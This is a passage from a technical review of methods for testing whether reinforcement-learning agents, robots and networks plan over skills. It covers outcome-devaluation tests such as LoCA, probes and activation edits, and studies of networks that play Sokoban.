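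The last method is to edit a reward or a skill model directly, if the agent stores it separately. This is the cleanest test of whether the upper level uses the edited reward or model when it chooses, but it doesn't test whether the agent could have learned about the change itself. The edit can also miss the part that is out of date, because a planner with a sound model of the world can still fail when its commands no longer have their usual effect. *Library of Hands* (2026) leaves a robot's predictive model and planner untouched and corrects only the link between the planner's commands and the robot's movements. When that link changed and later changed back, the correction more than doubled the planner's success.

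### The Local Change Adaptation tests

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, used further training near a change to test whether learning programs behave like planners. Their Local Change Adaptation setup, or LoCA, has two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides of a space. T1 lies in a small zone that the agent can enter but not leave. The test has three phases:

1. The agent trains everywhere. Reaching T1 earns 4 and reaching T2 earns 2.
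2. The reward at T1 drops to 1. The agent starts every attempt inside the zone around T1, so it sees nothing else.
3. The agent trains everywhere again, with the new rewards.

In a grid world with a discount of 0.97 per step, reaching T1 in a steps is at first better than reaching T2 in b steps if

4 × 0.97ᵃ > 2 × 0.97ᵇ

This holds unless T1 is at least 23 steps further away than T2. The grid was 25 cells long, so from most cells the best route led to T1 before the change and to T2 after it.

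During the third phase, van Seijen and colleagues regularly paused the training and measured f, the fraction of test runs that reached T2 in time. The LoCA regret adds up the shortfall:

regret = Σ (1 − f) × (training steps between tests)

If the tests come every 1,000 steps and an agent's fractions are 0, 0.5 and then always 1, its regret is 1,500. An ideal planner reaches T2 in every test, so its regret is 0.

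In the grid world, an agent that learned a model and recomputed all its values from it scored 0, even when it learned at a tenth of the usual speed. An agent with stored values scored about 14,900. On a task where the agent drives an underpowered car up a hill, MuZero's best score was about 2,200, compared with 7,300 for an agent with stored values. PlaNet, a program that searches a learned model before each action, never learned the task, so van Seijen and colleagues could not assess it.

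Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, objected that the speed of relearning in the third phase depends on many things besides planning, such as how well the agent explores. They instead tested agents during the second phase and classified each as adaptive or not. An agent is adaptive if it earns close to the maximum in both of the first two phases, from starting points across the space. An agent that never does well in the first phase is not classified.

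PlaNet and DreamerV2 both failed this test on a task that involved moving a two-jointed arm to a target. DreamerV2 trains its policy on experience imagined with a learned model, and both programs learn their models from a store of past experience. When Wan and colleagues kept the old experience after the change, DreamerV2 kept overestimating the reward at T1. When they cleared it, DreamerV2 learned the new reward at T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else. Neither program's failure shows that it did not plan. PlaNet, for example, compares predicted results before every action, but those predictions are wrong if its model is wrong.

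In a smaller experiment, Wan and colleagues tested two shallow planners in a grid world. Both had the same kind of model and chose actions by looking one step ahead and then using stored values. One also used its model to update the stored value of a random state at every step, and it adapted when the reward changed. The other updated only the value of the state it was in, and it failed to adapt even though it looked ahead at every choice. The test therefore detected whether the new reward had spread to the stored values of other states.

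The failed planner earned less than an agent with only stored values. That agent still went to T1 and collected a reward of 1 each time, while the planner mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. Average reward after a change therefore does not reliably show which agent plans.

### Later results

The failures of PlaNet and DreamerV2 were fixable. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) deleted old experience only near new experience, in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*. This removed the outdated rewards at T1 and kept the valid ones elsewhere, and both programs adapted much better. Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) had similar success in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using separate models for separate regions so that only the affected model had to change.

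Alver and colleagues point out that PlaNet plans when it chooses an action, while Dreamer plans in the background and then acts on a learned policy. Both can pass, so a pass shows that an agent used a model at some point, but not that it used one when choosing. They also added a version in which the zone around T1 becomes slippery. This makes the new model harder to learn, but T2 is still the better destination because of the drop in reward, so this version is a weak test of whether an agent can respond to a transition change.

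Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues describe LoCA as a tool for analysing one ability, not as a benchmark. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) also treats it as a narrow test. The paper concludes that an agent can learn a model and search it without being able to revise outdated predictions selectively, and that success with one local reward change wouldn't show that the agent has this broader ability.

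*Physical Experience Builds Continual Spatial World Models* (2026) changed a transition instead, by closing a gate on a maze route that the agent relied on. An agent that could not update its knowledge kept following the old route and failed. An agent that updated its knowledge from what it saw recovered after the gate came into view, and it recovered sooner when it could see further. An agent with full information gave up the route almost immediately. The second agent's detour came late because it learned of the closure late, so the delay did not indicate a weaker method of choosing routes.

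### Putting the change after a skill boundary

A LoCA test for skills uses room A in place of the zone around T1 and trains the agent further inside that room. It is the decisive test for telling a shallow planner from a reactive selector.

The reward has to come after the drive ends, so that the skill model's reward total doesn't hide it. The tester also has to block replay, because replay could let a reactive selector pass the same way the grid-world agent that updated random states did.

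LoCA results for multi-step models suggest a possible problem with skill models, which also predict many steps at once. Van Seijen and colleagues found that LoCA regret rose from about 1,700 for a model that predicted one step ahead to about 24,900 for two steps and 34,800 for five. The two- and five-step models took only the first action as an input. Later actions came from the agent's usual behaviour, so the predictions were still based on the agent heading for T1.

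A skill model won't go out of date when the robot's preferences change if it stops at the skill boundary, because the skill's own policy determines every action up to that point. If the drive to room A takes 30 steps and the model predicts 40, the last ten steps cover what the robot does in the room, and those predictions go out of date when its preferences change. A skill model can also go out of date if the drive changes during the extra training, which is a good reason to keep the lower level's weights fixed.

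### A network that adapts with fixed weights

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) used a model-free learning method to train a recurrent network on many episodes of a two-stage task. Each first action led to its usual second state 80% of the time, and the chances of reward in the two states changed occasionally. At every step the network also received its last action and last reward as inputs, so it could use its memory to track these changes.

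Across eight training runs, networks tested with their weights fixed showed the pattern expected of a planner: a reward after a rare transition made them more likely to switch their first action. In one trained network, the errors in predicted reward closely matched those of a planner (r² = 0.89) and were unrelated to those of an agent that used stored values.

These results show that a network can keep learning through its activity alone, and that training without a model can produce choices that look planned. They don't show that the network predicted where its actions would lead, because the hidden-state agent that Akam and colleagues simulated makes nearly the same choices. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), an earlier report of the effect, acknowledges this problem. The transitions in its task were the same in every episode, so the network had only one hidden fact to track.

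Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained networks on a two-stage decision task and compared them with several kinds of agent. Planners and agents that track a hidden state fitted the networks' behaviour best overall, but only the hidden-state agents correctly predicted the networks' choice probabilities on each trial. With more training, the networks became more like the hidden-state agents. This is fairly strong evidence against planning in those networks, though networks trained on more varied tasks might learn differently. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) also suggests that such networks mainly keep track of which familiar task they are in.

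Changing the transitions makes it harder for an agent to pass the test by recognising situations from training, but only if the changes are new to it. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* used a version of the task in which a cue announced when the usual transitions had reversed. According to the review *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks*, one pathway of the trained network showed the pattern expected from a planner, and the other showed the pattern expected from stored values. But two sets of transitions and two possible good states make only four combinations, which the network could learn to recognise, so a stricter test would keep one of them out of training.

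Each choice in these tasks is a single action, so the results concern planning in general, not planning over skills. For the robot, the training episodes could vary the parcels' values but always keep X in room A and Y in room B. The test would then swap the parcels for the first time, let the robot collect in each room, and carry the robot to the hall with its memory intact.

### Robots with an explicit upper level

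In many current robots, one model picks subtasks or intermediate targets and another moves the arm. The tester can record the messages between them, which is impossible with a rat. But the lower model often also receives the camera images and the instruction, so it may not need the message.

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, tested this on a robot model that they had built for the purpose. The upper level gave the lower level a position for the arm to reach, a command for the gripper and a number of steps. Xie and colleagues erased the target by replacing it with the arm's current position, and kept everything else the same. They used two measures:

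sensitivity = (change in actions when the target changes) / (change in actions when the random noise changes)

utility = (success rate with the target) − (success rate without it)

Erasing the target had little effect on success and changed the actions only 0.6% as much as changing the noise, the random input from which the lower level generates each movement. Xie and colleagues then redesigned the link so that the target reached every layer of the lower model. After this change, erasing the target reduced success on a set of long tasks by 7.4 percentage points.

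If a tester devalued an outcome for the original robot, the upper level might pick a new target while the arm kept moving as before. An observer who watched only the arm would conclude that the robot had not planned. The tester should therefore record the upper level's choice directly, and check beforehand that a different target makes the arm move somewhere else.

Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, separated the levels by keeping one of them fixed. Their agent plans at both levels to push a block to a goal. The upper level searches for intermediate targets, and the lower level searches for actions that reach them. With goals 50 steps away, the full agent succeeded 38.7% of the time, worse than the 52.7% achieved by the lower level alone. Replacing the upper level's targets with ones from successful recordings raised the success rate to 73.3%. The lower level could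 evidently reach good targets, so most of the fault lay in the upper level.

The upper level was still predicting, but it failed because it found moves that looked excellent at the end of the plan and led to poor first targets. Limiting the search to moves like those in the training data raised success to 48.7%, and following the planned targets in order, without choosing new ones on the way, raised it to 64.0%. Replacing one level's output can locate a fault, but it doesn't show whether that level plans.

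In other robots the lower level is the weaker part. *LADDER* (2026), a test of long manipulation tasks, found that one upper level wrongly marked 16.2% of its subtasks as finished. Extra checks reduced this to 3.4%. With those checks, only 7.1% of failures were related to the upper level, and the main remaining problem was handling the target objects. *LADDER* also tested upper levels without an arm, by showing them images and asking, for example, whether a subtask was complete.

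Sorting failures by their appearance is less reliable. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) counts both unstable grasps and endless repetition as failures of execution. But an arm may repeat a movement because its hand keeps slipping or because the upper level doesn't pick another subtask. *HELM* (2026) uses a measure closer to the upper level's choices. It records a failure when the agent carries on with later subtasks after a failed action and fails again within ten steps. Still, the upper level may not have detected the first failure, so the tester has to check what information it had.

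### When the target disappears

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed familiar tasks for robot models that turn images and an instruction directly into movements. The models succeeded more than 90% of the time on the original tasks but never on some of the changed ones.

In one task, a model had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the model grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, it closed its gripper where the bottle had been. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of meaningless letters.

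These persistent motions resemble a rat pressing a lever for devalued food, but they are weaker evidence about whether the model plans. Nobody had taught the model that the salad dressing was now worthless, and with the bottle gone it had no correct action to take. A planner that mistook the soup for the dressing would have done the same. The results are good evidence that the model relied on a remembered scene, but they do not show how it would choose between two targets it had recognised correctly.

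Moving the object tested execution more directly. OpenVLA and pi0 failed completely once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, while pi0.5 sometimes succeeded up to about 0.4 units. The arm often reached for the usual place. A lower level that looked for the object could have corrected this without planning, so the failure doesn't distinguish planning from stored responses.

Zhou and colleagues also combined two tasks that a model could do separately: putting a bowl on a stove and turning the stove on. The model consistently failed when given one instruction to do both. They interpret this as a failure to combine subtasks, but placing the bowl may leave the arm in a position from which the model never learned to turn on the stove. A tester could distinguish these explanations by moving the arm back to its usual starting position between the subtasks and giving the second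 instruction alone.

LIBERO-PRO scores the whole model, so it can't show which level adapted. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) describes a robot with an explicit upper level that searches a tree of possible subtasks and scores each one by its chance of success. That design would make the robot a planner over skills only if the scores determine what it does. To check this, a tester could lower the score of one later subtask and see whether the robot's first subtask changes.

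### Language-model agents with skill libraries

Some language-model agents keep their skills as written instructions, which a tester can read and edit. *EvolvingBrain* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) builds a library of such skills for agents whose weights stay fixed. Its "plan skills" describe how to complete a whole task, and its "action skills" describe how to reach a local goal. An action skill lists the conditions in which it applies, the steps to take and the conditions for stopping, much like the three parts of a skill in reinforcement learning. It also describes what success looks like, so it contains part of a skill model.

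Across three language models, the library raised success by an average of 11.64 percentage points in a Minecraft test and 8.44 points in DiscoveryWorld, a simulation of scientific work. The skills also helped in kinds of DiscoveryWorld task the agents had not practised. These figures measure how useful the library is, but they are not evidence of how the agent would choose after a tool stopped working as the library describes.

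Liu and colleagues keep the library fixed while the agent carries out a task, but a separate memory records obstacles and assumptions that have proved wrong. A tester could use that memory to inform the agent of a change in its environment. Suppose an agent can get metal either by smelting ore in a furnace or by trading, and its plan skill for smelting is usually faster. The tester starts the agent beside the furnace, lets it discover that the furnace now destroys ore, and saves the note in its memory. In the next task, an agent that looks far enough ahead should choose trading from the start, while one that only reacts should collect ore first and change its plan when it reaches the furnace.

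An agent might also avoid smelting just because the note mentions a problem with the furnace. As a control, another copy could get a note of the same length about a harmless fault, such as a broken light on the furnace. The tester should confirm that each note was in the text the model read before choosing, because a planner can't use a note that the memory search failed to find.

### A test of both levels

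No published study seems to have applied the same changes in outcomes and transitions to both levels of one trained agent. Caselli and colleagues replaced the upper level's output, and Xie and colleagues erased the target sent to the lower level. Neither group changed the value of an outcome and then tested the two levels in turn.

Such a test could work on the delivery robot if each level had a similar choice to make. Suppose both of its routes fork soon after the hall. On each route, the left branch has a charging strip worth 8, but its extra length subtracts 4.8, so it is worth 3.2 more than the right branch. The strips add the same amount to both drives, so "go to A" is still worth 3.2 more than "go to B". Under the choice rule from the devaluation example, the robot chooses room A 83% of the time and the left branch 83% of the time.

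The tester then makes two changes, each on separate copies of the trained robot. In one, parcel X becomes worthless and the robot trains only inside room A. In the other, both strips become worthless and the robot trains only in the left branches, past the forks. Each change reduces the gap between the options at one level by 8 and leaves the gap at the other level unchanged.

The procedure is:

1. Check that the robot does well in the unchanged world and that the command "go to B" really sends it to room B.
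2. To test the upper level, fix the weights of the skills. Make one of the changes, let the upper level train, then stop all learning and record the first skill it chooses in the hall.
3. To test the lower level, start with a fresh copy and replace the upper level's output with a constant "go to A". Make the same change, let the lower level train, then stop all learning and record which branch it takes at the fork.
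4. Repeat both tests with the other change.
5. Repeat everything with matched copies that train in the same places for equally long, but with the old rewards.
6. Let the tested level train everywhere in the changed world, to confirm that it can learn the better choice at all.

For levels that plan, the predicted choices after each change are:

| Test | Parcel X loses its worth | The strips lose their worth |
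|---|---|---|
| Skills fixed: chooses "go to A" | 8% | 83% |
| Upper level fixed: takes the left branch | 83% | 8% |

A level that relies on stored responses should stay at 83% in both columns. The matched copies show how much the extra training changes behaviour by itself:

effect = (after − before, with the change) − (after − before, with the old rewards)

If the rate of "go to A" falls from 83% to 30% after parcel X loses its value, and from 83% to 75% in the matched copies, the effect is −53 − (−8) = −45 percentage points.

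The tester can test transition changes in the same way. For the upper level, the tester swaps the parcels and lets the robot collect in both rooms. For the lower level, a movable wall past each fork makes the left entrance lead to the plain corridor and the right entrance to the corridor with the strip. The robot then trains only beyond the fork. Either swap turns a lead of 3.2 into a deficit of 3.2, so a planner's preference should fall from 83% to 17%.

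Fixing one level at a time matters because each level's behaviour can make the other's planning harder to assess. If the lower level takes a detour, the upper level may have no reason to switch away from room A. If the upper level does switch, few drives to room A are left to examine.

Some robots use the same network for both levels, so fixing the weights of one level also fixes those of the other. The tester can instead let the whole network train and hold one level's behaviour constant. To test the lower level, the tester feeds it commands recorded before the change. To test the upper level, the tester records its first command after the change and stops the robot before it moves. The shared training may still have altered both levels, so the comparison with the matched copies is even more important.

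## Looking for skill-level planning inside the network

Two delivery robots can make the same first choice in every behavioural test, for example when one is a planner with a wrong model, but their internal activity may still differ. Before a planner over skills leaves the hall, its network should represent where both "go to A" and "go to B" will end, including the one it rejects, because it has to compare them. Changing either prediction should change the choice.

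Finding only the predicted end state of the chosen skill would be weak evidence of planning. A reactive selector that has just chosen "go to A" may also carry a signal for room A, because the lower level needs that signal to steer. The prediction therefore has to appear in an earlier layer or round of processing than the first one where the tester can read off the chosen skill.

### Reading predicted ends with a probe

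A probe is a simple model, usually a linear one, that a tester trains to read one fact from a network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it runs. The robot's usual building is a poor place to train one. "Go to A" nearly always ends in room A there, so a probe could give the right answer just by recognising the skill. The tester needs many buildings in which the same two drives lead to different rooms, and a robot that has a floor plan of each. The procedure is:

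1. Put the robot in the hall of each building and record its activations at every stage up to its choice.
2. Return it to the same point, make it run each skill several times, including the one it rejected, and note where each run ends.
3. Train one probe per skill to predict those ends from the recorded activations.
4. Test the probes in new buildings.

With a planner, both probes should work before the choice appears, and when a probe reads a wrong end, the robot should tend to choose as if that end were right. With a reactive selector, the probes should do no better than probes trained on the robot's raw inputs. This comparison is the main control, because the floor plan shows where each drive leads, and a probe might compute the answer from it even if the network does not. Probes trained on shuffled labels, or on an untrained copy of the network, show how much success the procedure produces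 by chance.

A selector could still pass if its designers also trained it to predict its next observations, because it may then represent where both drives end without using that information to choose between them.

In a robot with a built-in planner, a probe can show whether the predictions make sense. Caselli and colleagues trained a decoder to turn their upper level's predicted states back into images. They also ran its predictive model on recorded moves and then on moves its search had selected, which helps separate faults in the model from faults in the search.

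Values are a worse target for a probe than ends, because a reactive selector also stores a value for every skill it rejects. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) probed three language models for the values of single actions. In one task, the model had to find its way through a small grid while seeing only the neighbouring squares. The probe identified the best move but the model chose a worse one in 34.2% to 58.3% of situations, depending on the model. The model chose the best move and the probe missed it in at most 1.8%. Some of the probe's success may come from its training on correct answers, but the gap is large enough to show that a tester can't infer a model's choice from the probe's output.

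### Brain activity for places people plan to visit

Doll and colleagues (2015) scanned the brains of 20 people to look for a related signal. Each of 272 trials began with a choice between two faces or between two tools. One face and one tool always led to a pair of scenes, and the other face and tool always led to a pair of body parts. Participants then chose one of the two pictures and sometimes won money. Someone who plans should use what they learn after choosing a face to judge the matching tool as well, while someone with only stored values has to learn about each separately. Participants used some of both strategies.

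Scenes and body parts activate different areas of the brain, which Doll and colleagues located in each person with separate scans. They measured activity in these areas during the first choice, on 68 trials where two grey boxes replaced the second pair of pictures, so the pictures could not have caused the activity. People whose choices showed more planning had more activity in the area for the category they chose to visit, relative to the area for the other category (estimate 0.46, p = 0.036). The relationship remained when the analysis included only trials where people visited the same category as on the previous trial (0.38, p = 0.026).

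People with more of this activity also had weaker signs of stored-value learning in the putamen, a region linked to habit (a correlation of −0.73). Doll and colleagues argue that a general difference in attention or motivation is therefore an unlikely explanation.

The results are fairly good evidence that planning in people is associated with brain activity representing future states, though they come from a small group. They don't show that people represented both alternatives, because the measure subtracted activity for the rejected category from activity for the chosen one. Brain scans of this kind are also too slow to show whether the activity came just before or after the decision. Each choice was also a single key press rather than a skill.

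### Editing a prediction

To find out whether a network uses a prediction, the tester can change it and watch the choice. If a linear probe reads the prediction as the product h·p, where h is the list of activations and p the probe's weights, the smallest edit that moves the reading to a target α is

new h = h + (α − h·p) p / ‖p‖²

where ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared weights. With weights of 3 and 4, a reading of 5 and a target of 30, the edit adds 3 to the first activation and 4 to the second. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used an edit of this type to raise readings that were too low. They found that a high target could make the network act randomly, while a low one might have no effect, so the tester should try several.

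Suppose the probe reads a 0.9 chance that "go to A" ends in room A, and the tester lowers it to 0.5. The planning equation then gives "go to A" a value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, while "go to B" stays at 6.4. Under the choice rule from the devaluation example, a planner should choose "go to A" 69% of the time instead of 83%.

A drop like this could also occur because the edit makes "go to A" less attractive in some other way. The tester can check by repeating it after the robot has learned that the parcels have swapped rooms. Room B is now the better one, so a prediction that "go to A" might end there should make the skill more attractive. The table gives the predicted share of trips on which a planner chooses "go to A":

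| Edited chance that "go to A" ends in room A | Room A worth 10, room B worth 6 | Room A worth 6, room B worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (no change) | 83% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 50% |

A reactive selector that has had time to relearn its stored values should stay at 83% in the first column and 17% in the second. An edit that only discourages "go to A" should lower the percentages in both columns.

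The tester should also edit the prediction for the skill that the robot usually rejects. In the original building, raising the predicted chance that "go to B" ends in room A to 0.9 gives both drives a value of 9.6, so a planner should choose each half the time. As controls, the tester can make edits of the same size in a random direction or in that of a probe trained on shuffled labels. Neither control should produce the pattern in the table.

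If editing the activations doesn't change the choice, the network may still use the prediction, because the probe may have picked up activity that only accompanies the prediction. When Luo and colleagues edited activations along their probe's direction, the effects were small and inconsistent. They then measured how activations differed between options or situations with different values, and used those differences as edits. These edits shifted the models' preferences more reliably, especially in later layers, while shuffled and random versions did not shift them consistently. On 100 new grids, the weakest model's success rate rose from 14% to 30%.

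Another method is to copy activations from one run into another. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) did this with language models writing rhyming couplets. In Gemma-3-27B, copying the activations at the line break changed the coming rhyme from about layer 30 onwards. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, only copying at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme. Those two models may simply attend back to that word when they produce the rhyme.

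When an edit takes effect also matters. Under the criteria in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), a representation of a future word counts as planning only if it also influences earlier words. If it acts only just before the word appears, the model is improvising. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that steering the rhyme changed the words leading up to it more than random sampling did in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion. If the delivery robot is planning, editing the predicted end of a drive should therefore change its choice in the hall, not just what it does at the door of the room.

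### Removing the skill model or the time to use it

A tester can disable a skill model by replacing its output with the average over many buildings. This is less disruptive than setting the output to zero, which the rest of the network may never have received as input. If each drive leads to either room equally often across the buildings, both drives now have a value of 8. A planner should then choose between them at random, while a selector should keep making the same choices as before.

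A planner might also keep stored values as a backup, so its choices in a familiar building could stay the same after its skill model is removed. It is better to test after room A has lost its worth. The intact planner then usually chooses "go to B", but without its skill model it would fall back on its old stored values and usually choose "go to A", as a selector would.

Removing part of a network can also cause general damage. The tester should therefore remove an equal number of other units for comparison, and check that the robot still reaches room B when told to go there. The robot should also still follow a lit sign marking the correct drive, since that choice requires no prediction.

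Cutting the upper level's computation time is easier in designs that have a switch for it. In *τ0-VLA* (2026), a robot's upper level can use its first proposal for the next subtask or do extra computation before deciding. A tester could change what a later subtask leads to, then force the upper level to use its first proposal. If the robot plans during the extra computation, the upper level should go back to the subtask it chose before the change, and the arm should carry out that subtask as well as before. A reactive selector should make the same choice with or without the extra computation, provided it has time for a lookup.

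A probe makes this test more specific. If the probe can decode the predicted ends only after a certain amount of computation, the robot should begin to respond to the change after about the same amount.

### Matching tests for the lower level

For the lower level, the tester holds the command fixed at "go to A" and edits a prediction about what happens after the drive, for example so that the network predicts "collect" will yield parcel Y in room A instead of parcel X. The robot's turns on the way should stay the same, whether its lower level plans the route or uses stored responses. If the tester makes the same edit in the hall and lets the upper level choose, an upper level that plans two skills ahead should become less likely to choose "go to A".

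The tester can check whether the lower level plans by recreating the detour test inside the network. This means editing a prediction about the route so that the network predicts boxes in the left branch. Only a lower level that plans should then turn right at the fork.

If the distant edit does change the robot's turns, the lower level may be looking past the end of the skill, or the upper level may be passing it more than the command. The edit may also have disturbed activations that the lower level uses for steering. An equally large edit to an irrelevant prediction, such as what lies in a room on another floor, would help detect such a disturbance.

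The tester can also switch the skill label midway. As the robot approaches the fork, the tester replaces the internal signal for "go to A" with a "go to B" signal recorded on another trip, and keeps it there. The robot should then head for room B from wherever it is. If it continues to room A, it may be running a fixed action sequence, or the tester may have found a signal that accompanies the skill without controlling it. As a control, the tester can copy in a "go to A" signal from another trip, which should change nothing. A successful switch shows that the label controls the lower level, but not whether the lower level plans, because it could pass this test either way.

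### Networks that play Sokoban

Researchers have used all three methods on networks that play Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network that repeats its computation several times before each move. It learned from reward alone and had no built-in model or search procedure. The best version solved 99% of ordinary test levels. Networks of this kind solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when they had to wait for up to ten steps at the start. A simpler recurrent network did not improve with waiting.

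In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues used probes to examine a network of this type. For each square of the board, the probes predicted the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Probes trained on the network's activations did far better than probes trained on the board alone. Waiting for five steps gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, and over those rounds the decoded plan came to match its later moves more closely. During training, the network began to benefit from waiting at about the time these representations of the plan formed.

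To test whether the plan affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. They edited the activations to mark squares on the short route as ones the player would never enter, and to encourage the first step of the long route. With edits to the last layer, the network took the long route and solved the level in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for edits of similar size from untrained probes. When they used the same method to make the network push a box the long way round, the corresponding figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. Because the edits changed the planned route itself, the results show that the plan guides behaviour, but not that the network chose the plan by comparing predicted results.

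Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar tests on difficult standard levels in 2024. Editing the planned direction of a box changed its movement as intended in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% when they counted success in any alternative direction that did not obviously ruin the level. They also trained probes to read which box the network would push next and which target it would fill next, the closest things in the network to skill labels. The probes predicted these with some success, scoring 74.2 and 54.3 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy, but edits based on them had the intended effect in only 5.5% and 4.6% of cases.

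Six extra thinking steps raised the network's success rate by 4.7%. On levels that it could solve only with this extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early without it. The network also sometimes walked in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box. Making it wait six steps eliminated about 75% of these circles, which suggests that it had learned to circle to get more time to think.

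The 2024 study found no sign that the network held several plans at once and compared them, though its researchers had low confidence in this negative result. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a more detailed analysis, found competing routes. The network stores planned moves in "path channels", sets of activations with one value for each square of the board. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, the network at first represented both, then rejected one when the route with slightly stronger activations suppressed the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between the two, both stayed active.

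Taufeeque and colleagues also repeatedly cleared what certain channels had stored from earlier steps. Clearing the 59 path channels reduced the share of solved levels by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. To account for the difference in group size, they also cleared 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the share still fell by 41.3%. This is good evidence that the stored plan matters for solving levels. Editing the path channels directly also worked better than editing through probes. For the player's own movements, direct editing succeeded in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe. They explain that the probes had given weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan.

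The connections between path channels contain part of a model of the game. They extend a planned route by one square in the direction of each move and stop it at walls. The network tends to pick whichever route links a box to a target first, which is usually the shorter one. It doesn't add up the rewards along each route, so a tester who expects edits to shift its choices exactly as the planning equation predicts could wrongly conclude that it doesn't plan.

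All the plans in these experiments consist of single moves, and the networks have no built-in upper level. Pushing a box all the way to a target could count as a skill, but the weak effects of the next-box and next-target edits give little reason to think the network chooses among such skills. The weak effects don't rule it out, since Taufeeque and colleagues suspected in 2024 that their edits had left contradictory information elsewhere in the network. The Sokoban studies show that probes, edits and removals can reveal learned planning over single moves. Whether these methods work equally well for skill models is still untested.

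### A learned upper level that switches skills

The closest work on skills is *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, by Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025). They trained networks to predict the next action of expert agents that visited coloured places in a certain order. One network learned from agents in a grid world, and another from a simulated four-legged robot. The training data did not include the agents' destinations, but a probe could read the current destination from the grid-world network's activations.

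Kobayashi and colleagues then trained a separate matrix U for each destination. Changing one layer's activations from e to e + Ue made the agent head for that destination. By switching matrices at the right moments, they got the agent to complete longer sequences of destinations, in orders that were not in its training data, with a high success rate. This is strong evidence that a skill label can control a lower level, even in a network that nobody designed with separate levels. The matrices worked best near the middle of the network, although the probe could still read the destination in the final layers, so the layer where a label is easiest to read may not be a good one to edit.

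In the next stage, a second network learned to generate these changes without any destination labels and to decide when to switch between them. It switched when the agents changed destination. Finally, a policy trained on reward learned to choose the changes. It solved tasks that ordinary reward training had failed to solve after a million episodes.

That policy is an upper level that chooses skills, but it could be choosing reactively, having learned which change to apply in each situation. The probe doesn't show whether the policy plans, because it read where an agent was already heading, not where each available skill would end. No published study seems to have edited the predicted end of a skill in a learned upper level and compared the resulting choices with the planning equation.

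This design would be a good place to look for skill-level planning. The original tasks rewarded only completing a whole sequence, so a tester would first have to retrain the policy with a separate, varying reward for each place. The tester could then run every available skill from the same starting point, record where each one ends, and train probes to predict those endpoints from the policy's activations just before it chooses a skill. If the policy plans over skills, editing a skill's predicted endpoint from blue to red should make the policy choose that skill more often when red is worth more, and less often when blue is worth more.
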